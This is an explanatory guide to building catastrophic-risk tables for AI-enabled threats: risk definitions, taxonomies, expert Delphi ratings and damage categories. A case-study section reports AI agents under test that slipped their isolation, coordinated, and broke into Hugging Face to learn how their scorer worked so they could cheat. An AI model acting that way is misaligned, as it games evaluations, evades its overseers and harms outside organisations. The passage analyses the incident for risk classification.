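# Catastrophic-risk tables for AI-enabled threats: classifying damage, ranking threats and finding what is left out

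## What a catastrophic-risk table contains

A catastrophic-risk table, which risk managers also call a risk register, lists threats that could do very great harm. Each row describes one threat, and the columns record what kinds of damage it could cause, how severe and how likely that damage is, and often who is responsible for preventing it. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, for example, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. RAND, a US research organisation, produced a Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment in 2024. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in several anonymous rounds) in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI.

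People build these tables to decide what to work on first. A government might use one to choose between a vaccine stockpile and spare transformers for the electricity grid, and an AI company might use one to decide whether to release a model now or test it for another month. Such choices also depend on cost, law and feasibility, so the table is rarely the only basis for them. In its glossary of risk terms, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which rest mainly on the risk assessment, from "risk-informed" ones, which also take other factors into account.

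### An invented example

The table below is an invented example. Its numbers are not estimates of any real risk.

| Row | Threat | Likelihood within five years | Deaths | Financial loss | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pandemic engineered with AI help | 0.3% (invented) | 10 million (invented) | No figure | No entry |
| B | AI-enabled attack on a power grid | 8% (invented) | 5,000 (invented) | $50 billion (invented) | No entry |
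| C | Gradual loss of trust in elections | No single event to give a probability for | No death count | No figure | Loss of public trust |

An AI-enabled threat is one that AI makes possible, more likely or more damaging. Pandemics and blackouts also happen without AI, so the likelihoods in rows A and B cover only cases in which AI plays a part. An empty cell means that nobody has supplied a figure, not that the figure is zero. Row A, for example, gives no cost for a pandemic that kills 10 million people.

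### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

In a catastrophic-risk table, the first column names the threat and the whole row describes the risk. The two words therefore need separate meanings here, though they are almost interchangeable in conversation.

DHS defines a threat as an occurrence, person, entity or action with the potential to do harm. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves something open to attack or susceptible to a hazard, such as a grid control system that outsiders can reach over the internet. A consequence is the effect of an event. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, reproduces the department's definition of risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, determined by its likelihood and consequences.

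For deliberate attacks the definitions turn into arithmetic. Analysts usually express the threat as the probability that an adversary attempts the attack, which depends on both intent and capability, and the vulnerability as the probability that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it:

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose the chance of a serious attempt on the grid within five years is 40% and one attempt in five would succeed. Multiplying these two numbers, which are also invented, gives the 8% in row B. Protecting control systems well enough to halve the success rate would lower that to 4%. Stocking spare transformers would not change the 8%, but it would reduce deaths and dollar losses because power would return sooner.

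AI can raise either factor. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) notes that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, making them faster and lowering the barrier to entry. A lower barrier probably means more attempts, and faster attacks leave defenders less time to react. The two factors also influence each other. DHS describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a defence by changing their target, timing or method, so barriers around one government building may lead attackers to target its neighbour instead. An analyst who lowers only the vulnerability figure may therefore overstate how much the defence reduced the risk.

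The arithmetic is simpler for accidents and natural hazards, because the threat is just the likelihood that the hazard appears. Misbehaving AI systems don't fit well into this division between deliberate threats and other hazards. DHS reserves the label "adaptive risk" for threats that humans cause on purpose, because people change their behaviour in response to protective measures. An AI agent that worked around a safeguard would adapt in much the same way, even with no human adversary behind it.

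### Kaplan and Garrick's definition

The definition behind most of these tables comes from two engineers who worked on nuclear risk. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. Attach to it a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*, and the result is a triplet. The risk is then the set of all the triplets:

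R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

This definition already describes a table with N rows. The threat column holds *s*, the likelihood column holds *p*, and the damage columns together hold *x*. When there are several types of damage, *x* is a list of numbers, such as 5,000 deaths and $50 billion for row B. The definition doesn't include columns for evidence, owner and mitigation, which are added so that readers can check the triplet and somebody can act on it.

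Without the likelihood column, the table is a set of pairs, ⟨s, x⟩, which Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. Row C is incomplete by this standard because it has a scenario and a kind of damage but no probability. It can't have one until somebody defines what would count as a loss of trust.

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as "probability and consequence", rather than the common "probability times consequence". A 0.3% chance of 10 million deaths and a 30% chance of 100,000 deaths both give 30,000 expected deaths, but a health service could perhaps prepare for the smaller disaster and might not survive the larger one. With several scenarios, the product gives only the average loss, while Kaplan and Garrick hold that the risk is the whole curve from which that average comes.

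Sorting the rows by damage and adding up the probabilities from the most damaging row downwards gives the curve. In the invented table, the chance of at least 10 million deaths is 0.3%, and the chance of at least 5,000 deaths is 0.3% + 8% = 8.3%. This sum is exact only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive. Rows A and B could both happen within five years, so 8.3% is slightly too high. Row C adds nothing to the curve, however much it matters, because the curve measures only deaths.

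Kaplan and Garrick treat the probability of an event that has never occurred as a degree of confidence, and they use a lottery to fix the scale. If a person draws one coupon blindfolded from a basket of a thousand numbered coupons, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence they have in drawing number 632 or lower. On this reading, someone who gives an engineered pandemic a 0.3% chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing one of three particular coupons. The probability represents a state of knowledge, so it can be well or badly founded even with no record of past cases to check it against.

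Kaplan and Garrick also answered an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment of nuclear accidents. Critics had argued that because there are infinitely many possible scenarios, any finite list is incomplete and nobody should trust it. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete, so they added a row, N + 1, labelled "other", which holds every unlisted scenario and has its own probability. The fact that none of those scenarios has happened yet is always available as evidence about that row. They rejected the conclusion that the reactors should therefore not be built, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap.

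### The usual columns

Each entry in the *threat* column needs to describe a specific scenario, because "pandemic" could mean a mild one or a devastating one, and the two deserve different scores. The UK Government scores a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, that means up to half the population falling ill.

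*Damage type* is the category of harm, such as deaths or financial loss. *Severity* is how much of that harm there would be, given either as a quantity or as a level on a scale, often from 1 to 5 with "catastrophic" at the top. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) distinguishes quantitative analysis, which computes probabilities and consequences, from qualitative assessment, which gives results as adjectives such as "small". A 1-to-5 scale is between the two. DHS calls such methods semi-quantitative and warns against carrying their numbers from one method to another. A severity of 4 in one table may mean far more damage than a 4 in another.

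A *likelihood* is meaningless without a time period. If the danger stays constant, 8% in five years is about 1.7% in one year and 3.3% in two. The choice of period can therefore change a threat's apparent rank. The UK register uses two years for malicious acts, because they change quickly, and five years for other risks. Its likelihood bands include 1–5% and 5–25%, so Row B would fall in the higher band over five years and the lower one over two.

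An *evidence* column lists the sources for the numbers and, ideally, which number each source supports. The UK register draws on the voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025. For row B, that event would be good evidence about what happens when a grid fails, but hardly any evidence about how often attackers using AI will cause a failure. Tables for the public often omit this column, though it is probably the one a sceptical reader would most want.

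The *owner* is whoever must act on a risk. The health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament that each risk in the UK register has a designated owner inside the lead government department (*Department of Health and Social Care*, 2025). In its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government says the energy department would lead on a national power outage, working with the grid operator to restore supply while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools. Row B therefore has a natural owner, but Row A is harder to assign because public health, counter-terrorism and AI regulation each cover part of it. Saeri and colleagues used ratings instead of a single owner. Their experts scored seven groups, from AI developers to the general public, on how responsible each was for a risk and, separately, how vulnerable each was to it.

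*Mitigation* means any measure that lowers the likelihood or the consequences. If row B's 8% already assumes today's grid defences, a reader who sees those defences in the mitigation column and lowers the figure has counted them twice. DHS distinguishes "baseline risk", the level with existing measures in place, from a hypothetical level with all controls removed. Saeri and colleagues dealt with double counting by asking for every severity rating under two stated conditions, one with no additional AI-specific measures and one with "pragmatic" ones.

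### Catalogue, register and matrix

The term "risk table" is used for three kinds of document. The first, a catalogue, lists and sorts risks without scoring them. The AI Risk Repository (Slattery et al.) is the largest catalogue for AI. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 groups. Readers can use a catalogue to check whether a danger has been overlooked, but not to decide which danger to tackle first.

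A register adds scores and usually an owner for each risk. The UK register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, for a total of 95 entries. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues turned a catalogue into something close to a register by using the repository's 24 groups as rows and having experts fill in the columns.

A risk matrix shows a register as a grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and each threat as a number in one cell. Officials like it because they can see the worst threats at a glance. In the 2026 UK matrix, a future pandemic sits at the highest impact level and the second-highest likelihood level. The matrix omits everything else in the register, including the evidence and the owner, and does not distinguish a threat that kills people from one that costs money. Row C would not appear, because the UK puts long-running problems of that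 sort, such as climate change and the evolving impact of AI, in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis with its own method.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. They place these tools at different stages of risk assessment. Catalogues help identify risks, and Delphi studies help analyse them, which includes estimating how likely they are. Matrices come last, in evaluation, to help judge whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment.

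### From failure worksheets to AI risks

Catastrophic-risk tables use a format that dates back to the 1940s, when the US armed forces developed a table of equipment failures. NASA issued its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out a worksheet similar to today's risk registers. Each row described one way a part could fail. The columns covered the failure's cause, its effects at three levels (the part, the assembly around it and the whole system), how an operator would notice it, what would compensate for it, and its severity category. The categories ranged from I ("catastrophic"), for a failure that might cause death or the loss of a weapon system such as an aircraft or ship, to IV ("minor"), for one that would require unscheduled repairs.

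Where data allowed, engineers went on to calculate a criticality number for each failure:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the rate at which the part fails, α is the share of its failures that take this particular form, β is the chance that such a failure leads to the stated harm, and t is the operating time. Engineers could look up λ for electronic parts in a handbook, but no handbook has a failure rate for row A. This is the main thing lost when the format moved from machines to societies. The columns stayed the same, but the numbers in them now depend much more on judgement.

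Analysts filling in the worksheet also had to treat each failure as the only one in the system. The Department of Defense made exceptions, for instance where a first failure would go unnoticed and a second could then be catastrophic. This rule suits a machine better than it suits society. A national register has the same limitation when read one row at a time, though the UK's linked scenarios partly correct it.

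The UK Cabinet Office published the first National Risk Register in 2008, applying the row-and-column form to floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. AI researchers came to the form separately, through taxonomies and engineering methods. Koessler and Schuett trace taxonomies of dangerous AI back to 2015 and cite several attempts from 2020 onwards to adapt engineers' failure analysis to AI systems. They left methods designed for hardware reliability out of their own selection. They strongly recommended taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices, but cautioned that borrowed techniques would not be enough and that companies also needed to test their models directly for dangerous capabilities. Governments have since begun keeping registers for AI alone. The UK's science and technology department has one covering national security, defence, the economy and society, and it includes scenarios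 in which humans lose control of AI, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

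## Decide what counts as one threat

Row B of the invented table is an AI-enabled attack on a power grid. An analyst worried about the resulting blackout could instead have listed the blackout itself, the people who would cause it, the AI model that would help them, or the commercial pressure that put that model on the market. The likelihood column would measure something different in each case.

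| Unit | A row about the same danger | What the likelihood column measures |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A week-long regional blackout in which AI played a part | The chance of the blackout, from any cause involving AI |
| Misuse by an actor | A hostile state uses AI to attack the grid | The chance that this attacker tries and succeeds |
| Dangerous capability | An AI model can find and exploit flaws in grid control software | Either the chance that such a model exists or the chance that it leads to harm |
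| System failure | AI software that balances supply and demand fails in a heatwave | The chance of a malfunction, with no attacker |
| Driver | Developers release models early to beat competitors | The chance of a condition that may already hold |

The event row is at least as likely as the misuse row or the system-failure row, because it includes the blackouts that either would cause. Capabilities and drivers are harder to place. If a model that can attack grids already exists, its likelihood is 100%. An analyst who pairs that figure with the damage from a blackout ranks the capability as though the blackout were certain.

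Events are the easiest unit to check afterwards, since people can usually agree on whether a blackout happened. They are less helpful for prevention, because a hostile state or faulty software could cause the same blackout, and different people would have to do different work to prevent each.

### Splitting rows and counting harm twice

Suppose the analyst splits row B into three rows, for attacks by states, criminal gangs and lone individuals. If at most one of these attacks can happen, the three likelihoods must add up to the original 8%, perhaps as 4%, 2.5% and 1.5%. If the attacks are independent and equally likely, each has a chance of about 2.7%, because 1 − (1 − 0.027)³ is roughly 8%. Either way, all three rows drop from the UK register's 5–25% band into its 1–5% band. An unrelated threat with a 6% likelihood now ranks above all three rows, although the chance of some kind of grid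 attack is still 8%.

Merging rows has the opposite effect. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "weapons and cyberattacks", one of the 24 rows in their Delphi study, covers everything from national autonomous-weapons programmes to lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools. They kept the rows broad because the survey was already long and finer rows would have overburdened the experts. A row this broad will tend to rank high partly because it contains so much. A simple check is to split the broadest rows, merge the narrowest and rank the threats again. If a threat's rank changes a lot, its original rank depended heavily on how the rows were worded.

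Splitting by type of damage causes a different error. If one row covers the deaths from a grid attack and another covers the financial loss, each row keeps the full 8% because the same attack causes both. Adding the rows counts that attack twice and gives 16%.

Rows can also overlap without anyone having split them. Imagine adding a row D to the invented table, "an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities causes 10 million deaths", with a likelihood of 0.4%. Of that, 0.3 points are the engineered pandemic already in row A, and the remaining 0.1 covers accidents and AI systems acting on their own. The chance that at least one of the two rows comes true is:

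P(A or D) = P(A) + P(D) − P(A and D) = 0.3% + 0.4% − 0.3% = 0.4%

Adding the rows without the subtraction gives 0.7%, or 70,000 expected deaths instead of 40,000. The error also inflates the benefit of mitigation, so a vaccine stockpile that halved the deaths would appear to save 35,000 lives on average instead of 20,000. This affects anyone who adds rows, counts them or divides a budget among them, but not someone who reads one row at a time.

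### The AI Risk Repository and its two taxonomies

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, had to choose a unit for a much larger collection. In April 2024 they searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classify risks from AI. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions which records to show next, and stopped when relevant ones no longer appeared. The search yielded 43 documents, and expert recommendations had added 31 more by December 2025, for a total of 74.

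The team then copied out the risks in their original wording. Each category or sub-category in a source document counted as one risk, so a framework with a heading "privacy risks" and a sub-heading about leaked personal data contributed two. A danger that appears in thirty frameworks is therefore in the list at least thirty times. The total of 1,725 counts descriptions, and the number of separate threats must be much smaller.

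To sort the entries, the researchers took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the risks into it, changed the categories where they failed to fit, and repeated the process. Their starting point was a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The result is the Domain Taxonomy, with seven domains and 24 subdomains:

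| Domain | Subdomains (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
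| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and poorer jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

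These subdomains mix several kinds of unit. "Fraud and scams" is misuse by an actor, "lack of robustness" is a system failure, and "governance failure" is a driver. "Inequality and poorer jobs" is a harm, which could have many causes. None of the 24 is an event that somebody could date. (It is safer to cite them by name than by number: the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, numbers cyberattacks and fraud in the opposite order from the paper.)

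A separate Causal Taxonomy classifies how each risk arises by *entity* (whether a human or an AI system causes it), *intent* (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and *timing* (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each category also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Row A, the engineered pandemic, would probably be human, intentional and post-deployment.

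Slattery and colleagues coded what the source documents said, so their results describe how people write about AI risk. They coded 42% of the risks as caused by AI systems and 38% as caused by humans, but these figures are not evidence of how often either causes harm. Only one reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

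In the Causal Taxonomy, each risk has only one answer to each question. But the researchers acknowledge that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors. They therefore placed each risk only in its most relevant category, which works well enough for a catalogue, where the aim is to find risks again.

### What happens when experts score overlapping rows

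The taxonomy works less well when its categories become rows with probabilities. Saeri and colleagues say in a methods supplement that the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. This contradicts the Repository paper, although several people worked on both. It is also hard to reconcile with a footnote in their own study, where they concede that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

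The footnote's rule for telling the two apart does not settle the bioweapon case. It puts harm that requires a human to wield AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities. Because the second category includes misuse, bioweapons could fit either. An expert asked about dangerous capabilities has no reason to leave out bioweapons, which may be the first example that comes to mind.

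With no further AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. The closeness of these figures is only weak evidence that the experts had mostly the same disasters in mind, because two separate dangers could get similar scores and the two groups of raters were not identical. If the figures are treated as a single set of probabilities, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the two rows is between 21.5%, if every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks also counts as one from dangerous capabilities, and 42.5%, if the two never both happen.

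The same uncertainty affects the study's most quotable result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that this doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which they did not ask about. If the 18 risks were independent, that chance would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all the experts were imagining the same few disasters under different names, it could be as low as 21.5%. The number 18 also depends on how the Repository divides risks into categories.

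"Competitive dynamics", which the experts put at 16.6%, raises a different problem because it drives other threats. A race between developers kills nobody directly, so if it leads to a million deaths, they will come from something like a cyberattack or a pandemic, which already has a row in the table. The experts said that race pressures help enable the most severe risks.

One way to score a driver is to ask how much it adds to the other rows. Suppose there is an 80% chance of an intense race, and that a certain harm has a 10% chance of happening with the race and 6% without it. (These numbers are again invented.) The harm's overall likelihood is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 6% = 9.2%. If the race is what makes the difference, its contribution is:

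P(race) × [P(harm, given a race) − P(harm, given no race)] = 0.8 × (10% − 6%) = 3.2 percentage points

Those 3.2 points are already included in the 9.2%, so a separate row for the race would count them twice. There is still a good argument for including drivers in the table. An agreement that slowed the race might lower a dozen rows slightly, and a reader looking for the best remedy for any one row would miss it. Listing drivers separately, with the rows each one affects, and leaving them out of any total keeps them visible without double counting.

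### Sorting by cause, and AI as an amplifier

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by source into four categories: malicious use; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them; organisational risks, meaning accidents that arise from human error and complex systems; and rogue AIs, which people fail to control.

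Three of the four fit the Repository's causal codes fairly easily. Malicious use is human and intentional, organisational risk is human and unintentional, and with a rogue AI the responsible entity is the AI system. The race has no obvious code because it is a condition under which both people and AI systems act. The Domain Taxonomy has close matches for the race and for rogue AIs, but it spreads organisational accidents across several subdomains.

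The four categories are useful for prevention because each suggests a different remedy. For example, restricting access to dangerous models may hinder a terrorist, but a careless laboratory needs a better safety culture. The categories would overlap badly as rows in a table of probabilities, because one catastrophe can belong to several of them. If a company skipped security checks to beat a rival, a thief stole its model, and the thief's customers used it to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic would involve a race, an organisational failure and malicious use.

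RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment sorts mainly by hazard, listing AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. But it treats AI partly as an amplifier of the nuclear, pandemic and climate risks, so a table built this way would show much of the danger from AI as higher numbers in the rows for other hazards.

Suppose a pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 2% chance of happening within five years in a world without AI, and a 2.2% chance in the world as it is. The amplifier approach puts 2.2% in the pandemic row and notes that AI accounts for 0.2 points. Row A of the invented table gives 0.3%, because it covers every such pandemic in which AI plays a part, including some that the attackers would have caused without it. Both AI figures can be right, but they measure different things, so a table should state which one it uses.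 An analyst who puts 2.2% in a pandemic row and 0.3% in an AI row counts some pandemics twice.

Treating AI as an amplifier of existing risks is practical because a row such as pandemics already has an owner and at least some historical record for analysts to start from. But AI's total contribution is then split across many rows, so nobody sees the sum. The UK register is open to the same objection, since it gives AI no row of its own among acute risks. The approach also doesn't fit dangers such as AI systems escaping human control, where there is no older risk to amplify.

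### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

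Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI, in its technical report, puts more weight on a search for solutions. Before OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

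| Scheme | Where the break-in could go |
|---|---|
| Repository: entity | AI, or "other" |
| Repository: intent | Intentional, or unintentional |
| Repository: timing | Pre-deployment, or "other" |
| Repository: domain | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; multi-agent risks; security vulnerabilities; cyberattacks and weapons |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs, or organisational risks |
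| AI as amplifier | Cyber attack |

The *intent* code depends on whose goal the coder has in mind. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", which is true in the sense that OpenAI did not intend them. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, expecting it to help the group's attempts to cheat. The break-in is therefore intentional if the entity is the AI system, but unintentional if the entity is the company that ran the test.

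There is a reasonable case for naming the company, OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On June 27 its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 they took a compromised server offline, and cyber testing resumed two days later. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, this history supports classifying the case as organisational risk as strongly as the agents' behaviour supports classifying it under rogue AIs. Neither investigation gives evidence that competition with other developers played a part, so placing the case under the AI race would be a guess.

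*Timing* is hard to classify because the research model was unreleased and GPT-5.6 Sol is public, though it ran without its usual safeguards in these tests. "Pre-deployment" fits most of the agents, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that nobody outside the company was at risk.

The break-in was plainly a cyberattack, but it falls outside the domain definitions because no human carried it out. The Repository defines the cyberattack subdomain as people *using* AI systems to attack, and the Delphi study's footnote also requires a human to wield the weapon. The best single category is probably "AI pursuing its own goals", whose definition mentions reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. But filing the case only there omits it from multi-agent risks, although the agents' cooperation was perhaps its most unusual feature. The amplifier approach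 has a similar problem, because it assumes an attacker whose powers AI increases, and here the AI agents were the attackers.

These choices affect the numbers as well as the labels. Someone who estimates likelihoods by counting past incidents would count this one five times if it appeared in all five domains. If it appeared only under "AI pursuing its own goals", an official responsible for cyber security might never see it. The number of incidents is also debatable. There was one underlying cause, but about 700 agents attacked, and they got into the systems or accounts of at least four parties: Hugging Face, a customer of a cloud provider, a user of another online service, and OpenAI itself. OpenAI treats the activity against its own infrastructure as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

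An event is probably the best unit for a case like this. The row would read something like "AI agents under test break into another organisation's systems", with a stated rule for when related break-ins count as one event. Separate columns would list the responsible entity, the capabilities involved and the drivers, with room for several entries in each. An official searching for cyberattacks and a researcher searching for multi-agent failures would then find the same incident, and the table would count it only once.

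## Sort the damage into types

If the invented table recorded only deaths, the engineered pandemic in row A would count as 2,000 times as bad as the grid attack in row B, and the loss of trust in elections in row C would not count as damage. Deaths are still a useful measure, because people can nearly always agree on whether somebody has died, and an analyst can compare a pandemic with a blackout without deciding how many dollars a life is worth.

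But counting only deaths can miss a catastrophe. RAND wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) to help DHS and FEMA comply with a 2022 law. The report gives the example of a disaster that kills few people compared with human extinction but brings civil society to a halt. Willis and colleagues also hoped that considering other kinds of damage would reveal ways to manage risk that a count of lives would hide. In row B, for example, a stock of spare transformers might save only a few hundred lives but reopen factories and schools a month earlier. An official who looked only at deaths could easily decide not to buy them.

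### RAND's four categories

Willis and colleagues sort damage into four categories. Mortality is the number of deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude. Ecosystem instability is disruption to the natural systems that people depend on. Societal instability is disruption to the economy and government. Reduced human capability covers losses of well-being, such as poor health or less control over one's surroundings. They measure each category on the scales below, where a dash marks a measure that does not apply.

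| Category | Deaths in the first few years | Intensity | Geographic extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Under 10 million; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; a billion or more | – | – | – |
| Ecosystem instability | – | Less-than-significant degradation; significant degradation; shift to a fundamentally different equilibrium; destruction | One region at most; a continent; a hemisphere; the whole world | Years at most; decades; at least centuries |
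| Societal instability | – | Economic losses of varying extents; governance failures of varying degrees | Same levels | Same levels |
| Reduced human capability | – | Less-than-significant loss of some capabilities; significant loss of some; complete loss of all | Same levels | Same levels |

Row A, with 10 million deaths, belongs in "tens of millions". Row B's 5,000 deaths put it at the bottom level, along with any disaster that kills two million. Such a coarse scale suits threats to civilisation, but an electricity regulator would need finer levels. The phrase "varying extents" sets no levels for societal instability, so each user has to decide what counts as a small or large loss.

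The human capability category comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of things people need to be able to do and be. RAND's team took three main examples from it: bodily health and integrity, affiliation with other people, and control over one's environment. They call this the hardest of the four categories to define, because a precise definition would have to settle what it means to be human and what people would collectively regard as a reduced state. So they deliberately left it as a loose consideration for analysts that allows for different theories.

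That decision means two analysts could fill in the same cell quite differently without either being wrong, but it is probably worthwhile for at least one AI threat. If AI systems took control of the world and kept everyone alive and comfortable, the mortality and ecosystem cells might be empty. The end of human government would count as societal instability, but people's loss of control over their own lives fits best under capability.

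### Research on how people judge risks

Willis and colleagues justify looking beyond deaths by citing research on how people perceive and rank risks. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein identified two groups of qualities that shape these judgements in studies of technologies. "Dread" covers risks that people find uncontrollable, deadly, unfair or involuntary, or that threaten future generations. "Unknown" covers risks that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. People tend to see the hazards they dread as riskier and to call more strongly for regulating them.

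Later research on other kinds of risk lengthened the list. Studies of environmental risk included harm to ecosystems, loss of the benefits people get from them, and damage to the beauty of a landscape. Studies of homeland security included economic damage, disruption of infrastructure and governance, and harm to national well-being. RAND's economic and governance measures follow from the homeland security studies.

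Three of the nine entries on the homeland security list, however, are not kinds of damage. Frequency, predictability and uncertainty describe how often a threat occurs or how well anyone understands it, so they belong in the likelihood and evidence columns. An analyst who scored uncertainty as damage would make a threat look worse because nobody had studied it.

People also judge scale poorly. Slovic uses "psychic numbing" to describe how people respond less to each further increase in a death toll. He quotes the Nobel laureate Albert von Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one person in trouble but could not multiply individual suffering by a hundred million. The research is therefore better evidence for which losses a table should include than for how to weight them. It also doesn't single out RAND's four categories. Willis and colleagues argue only that the four are broad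 enough to cover the other losses, with illness counted under human capability and species loss under ecosystem instability.

### Labelling harm from AI incidents

RAND's categories are for disasters that threaten civilisation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, based its framework on past incidents instead. Its staff built the framework from what they learned by labelling about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI.

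*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe it and verify it afterwards. It includes injury and death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Nobody can observe intangible harm directly, although it may have visible effects. Its suggested categories are harmful content, bias, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasion of privacy. Both types also have an "other" category.

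Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but one incident can cause both. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The debts that followed were a tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, and the resulting discrimination against immigrant families was an intangible harm.

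CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more about tangible harm. Its annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some readers would call that a disappointing broadcast, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Counting such cases separately keeps disputes about them from making the figures for injuries and financial losses less reliable.

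CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label incidents, covers 1,600, according to its *How is AI harming us?*. Its developer, Mylius (2025), explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the AI Risk Repository's domains were not enough because they describe types of risk and do not record loss of life, financial loss or damage to property. He therefore added a separate harm scale with ten categories, based on CSET's.

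The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can trust) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't tell from that rating whether an incident caused slight harm, no harm or harm that the journalist left out.

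The language model has the same difficulty as CSET's annotators. In spot checks of an early version, Mylius found that its severity ratings might differ from a human's by one or two levels in roughly 20% of incidents, and that gaps were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones. The Tracker's team now says the model agrees with expert consensus about as much as two human experts agree with each other.

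### The UK's seven dimensions

The UK register serves emergency planners, and its damage types reflect that. The UK Government assesses impact in 2026 under seven headings, which the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains in more detail:

- *Human welfare*: deaths, injuries, illness, mental health, and the need for evacuation or shelter.
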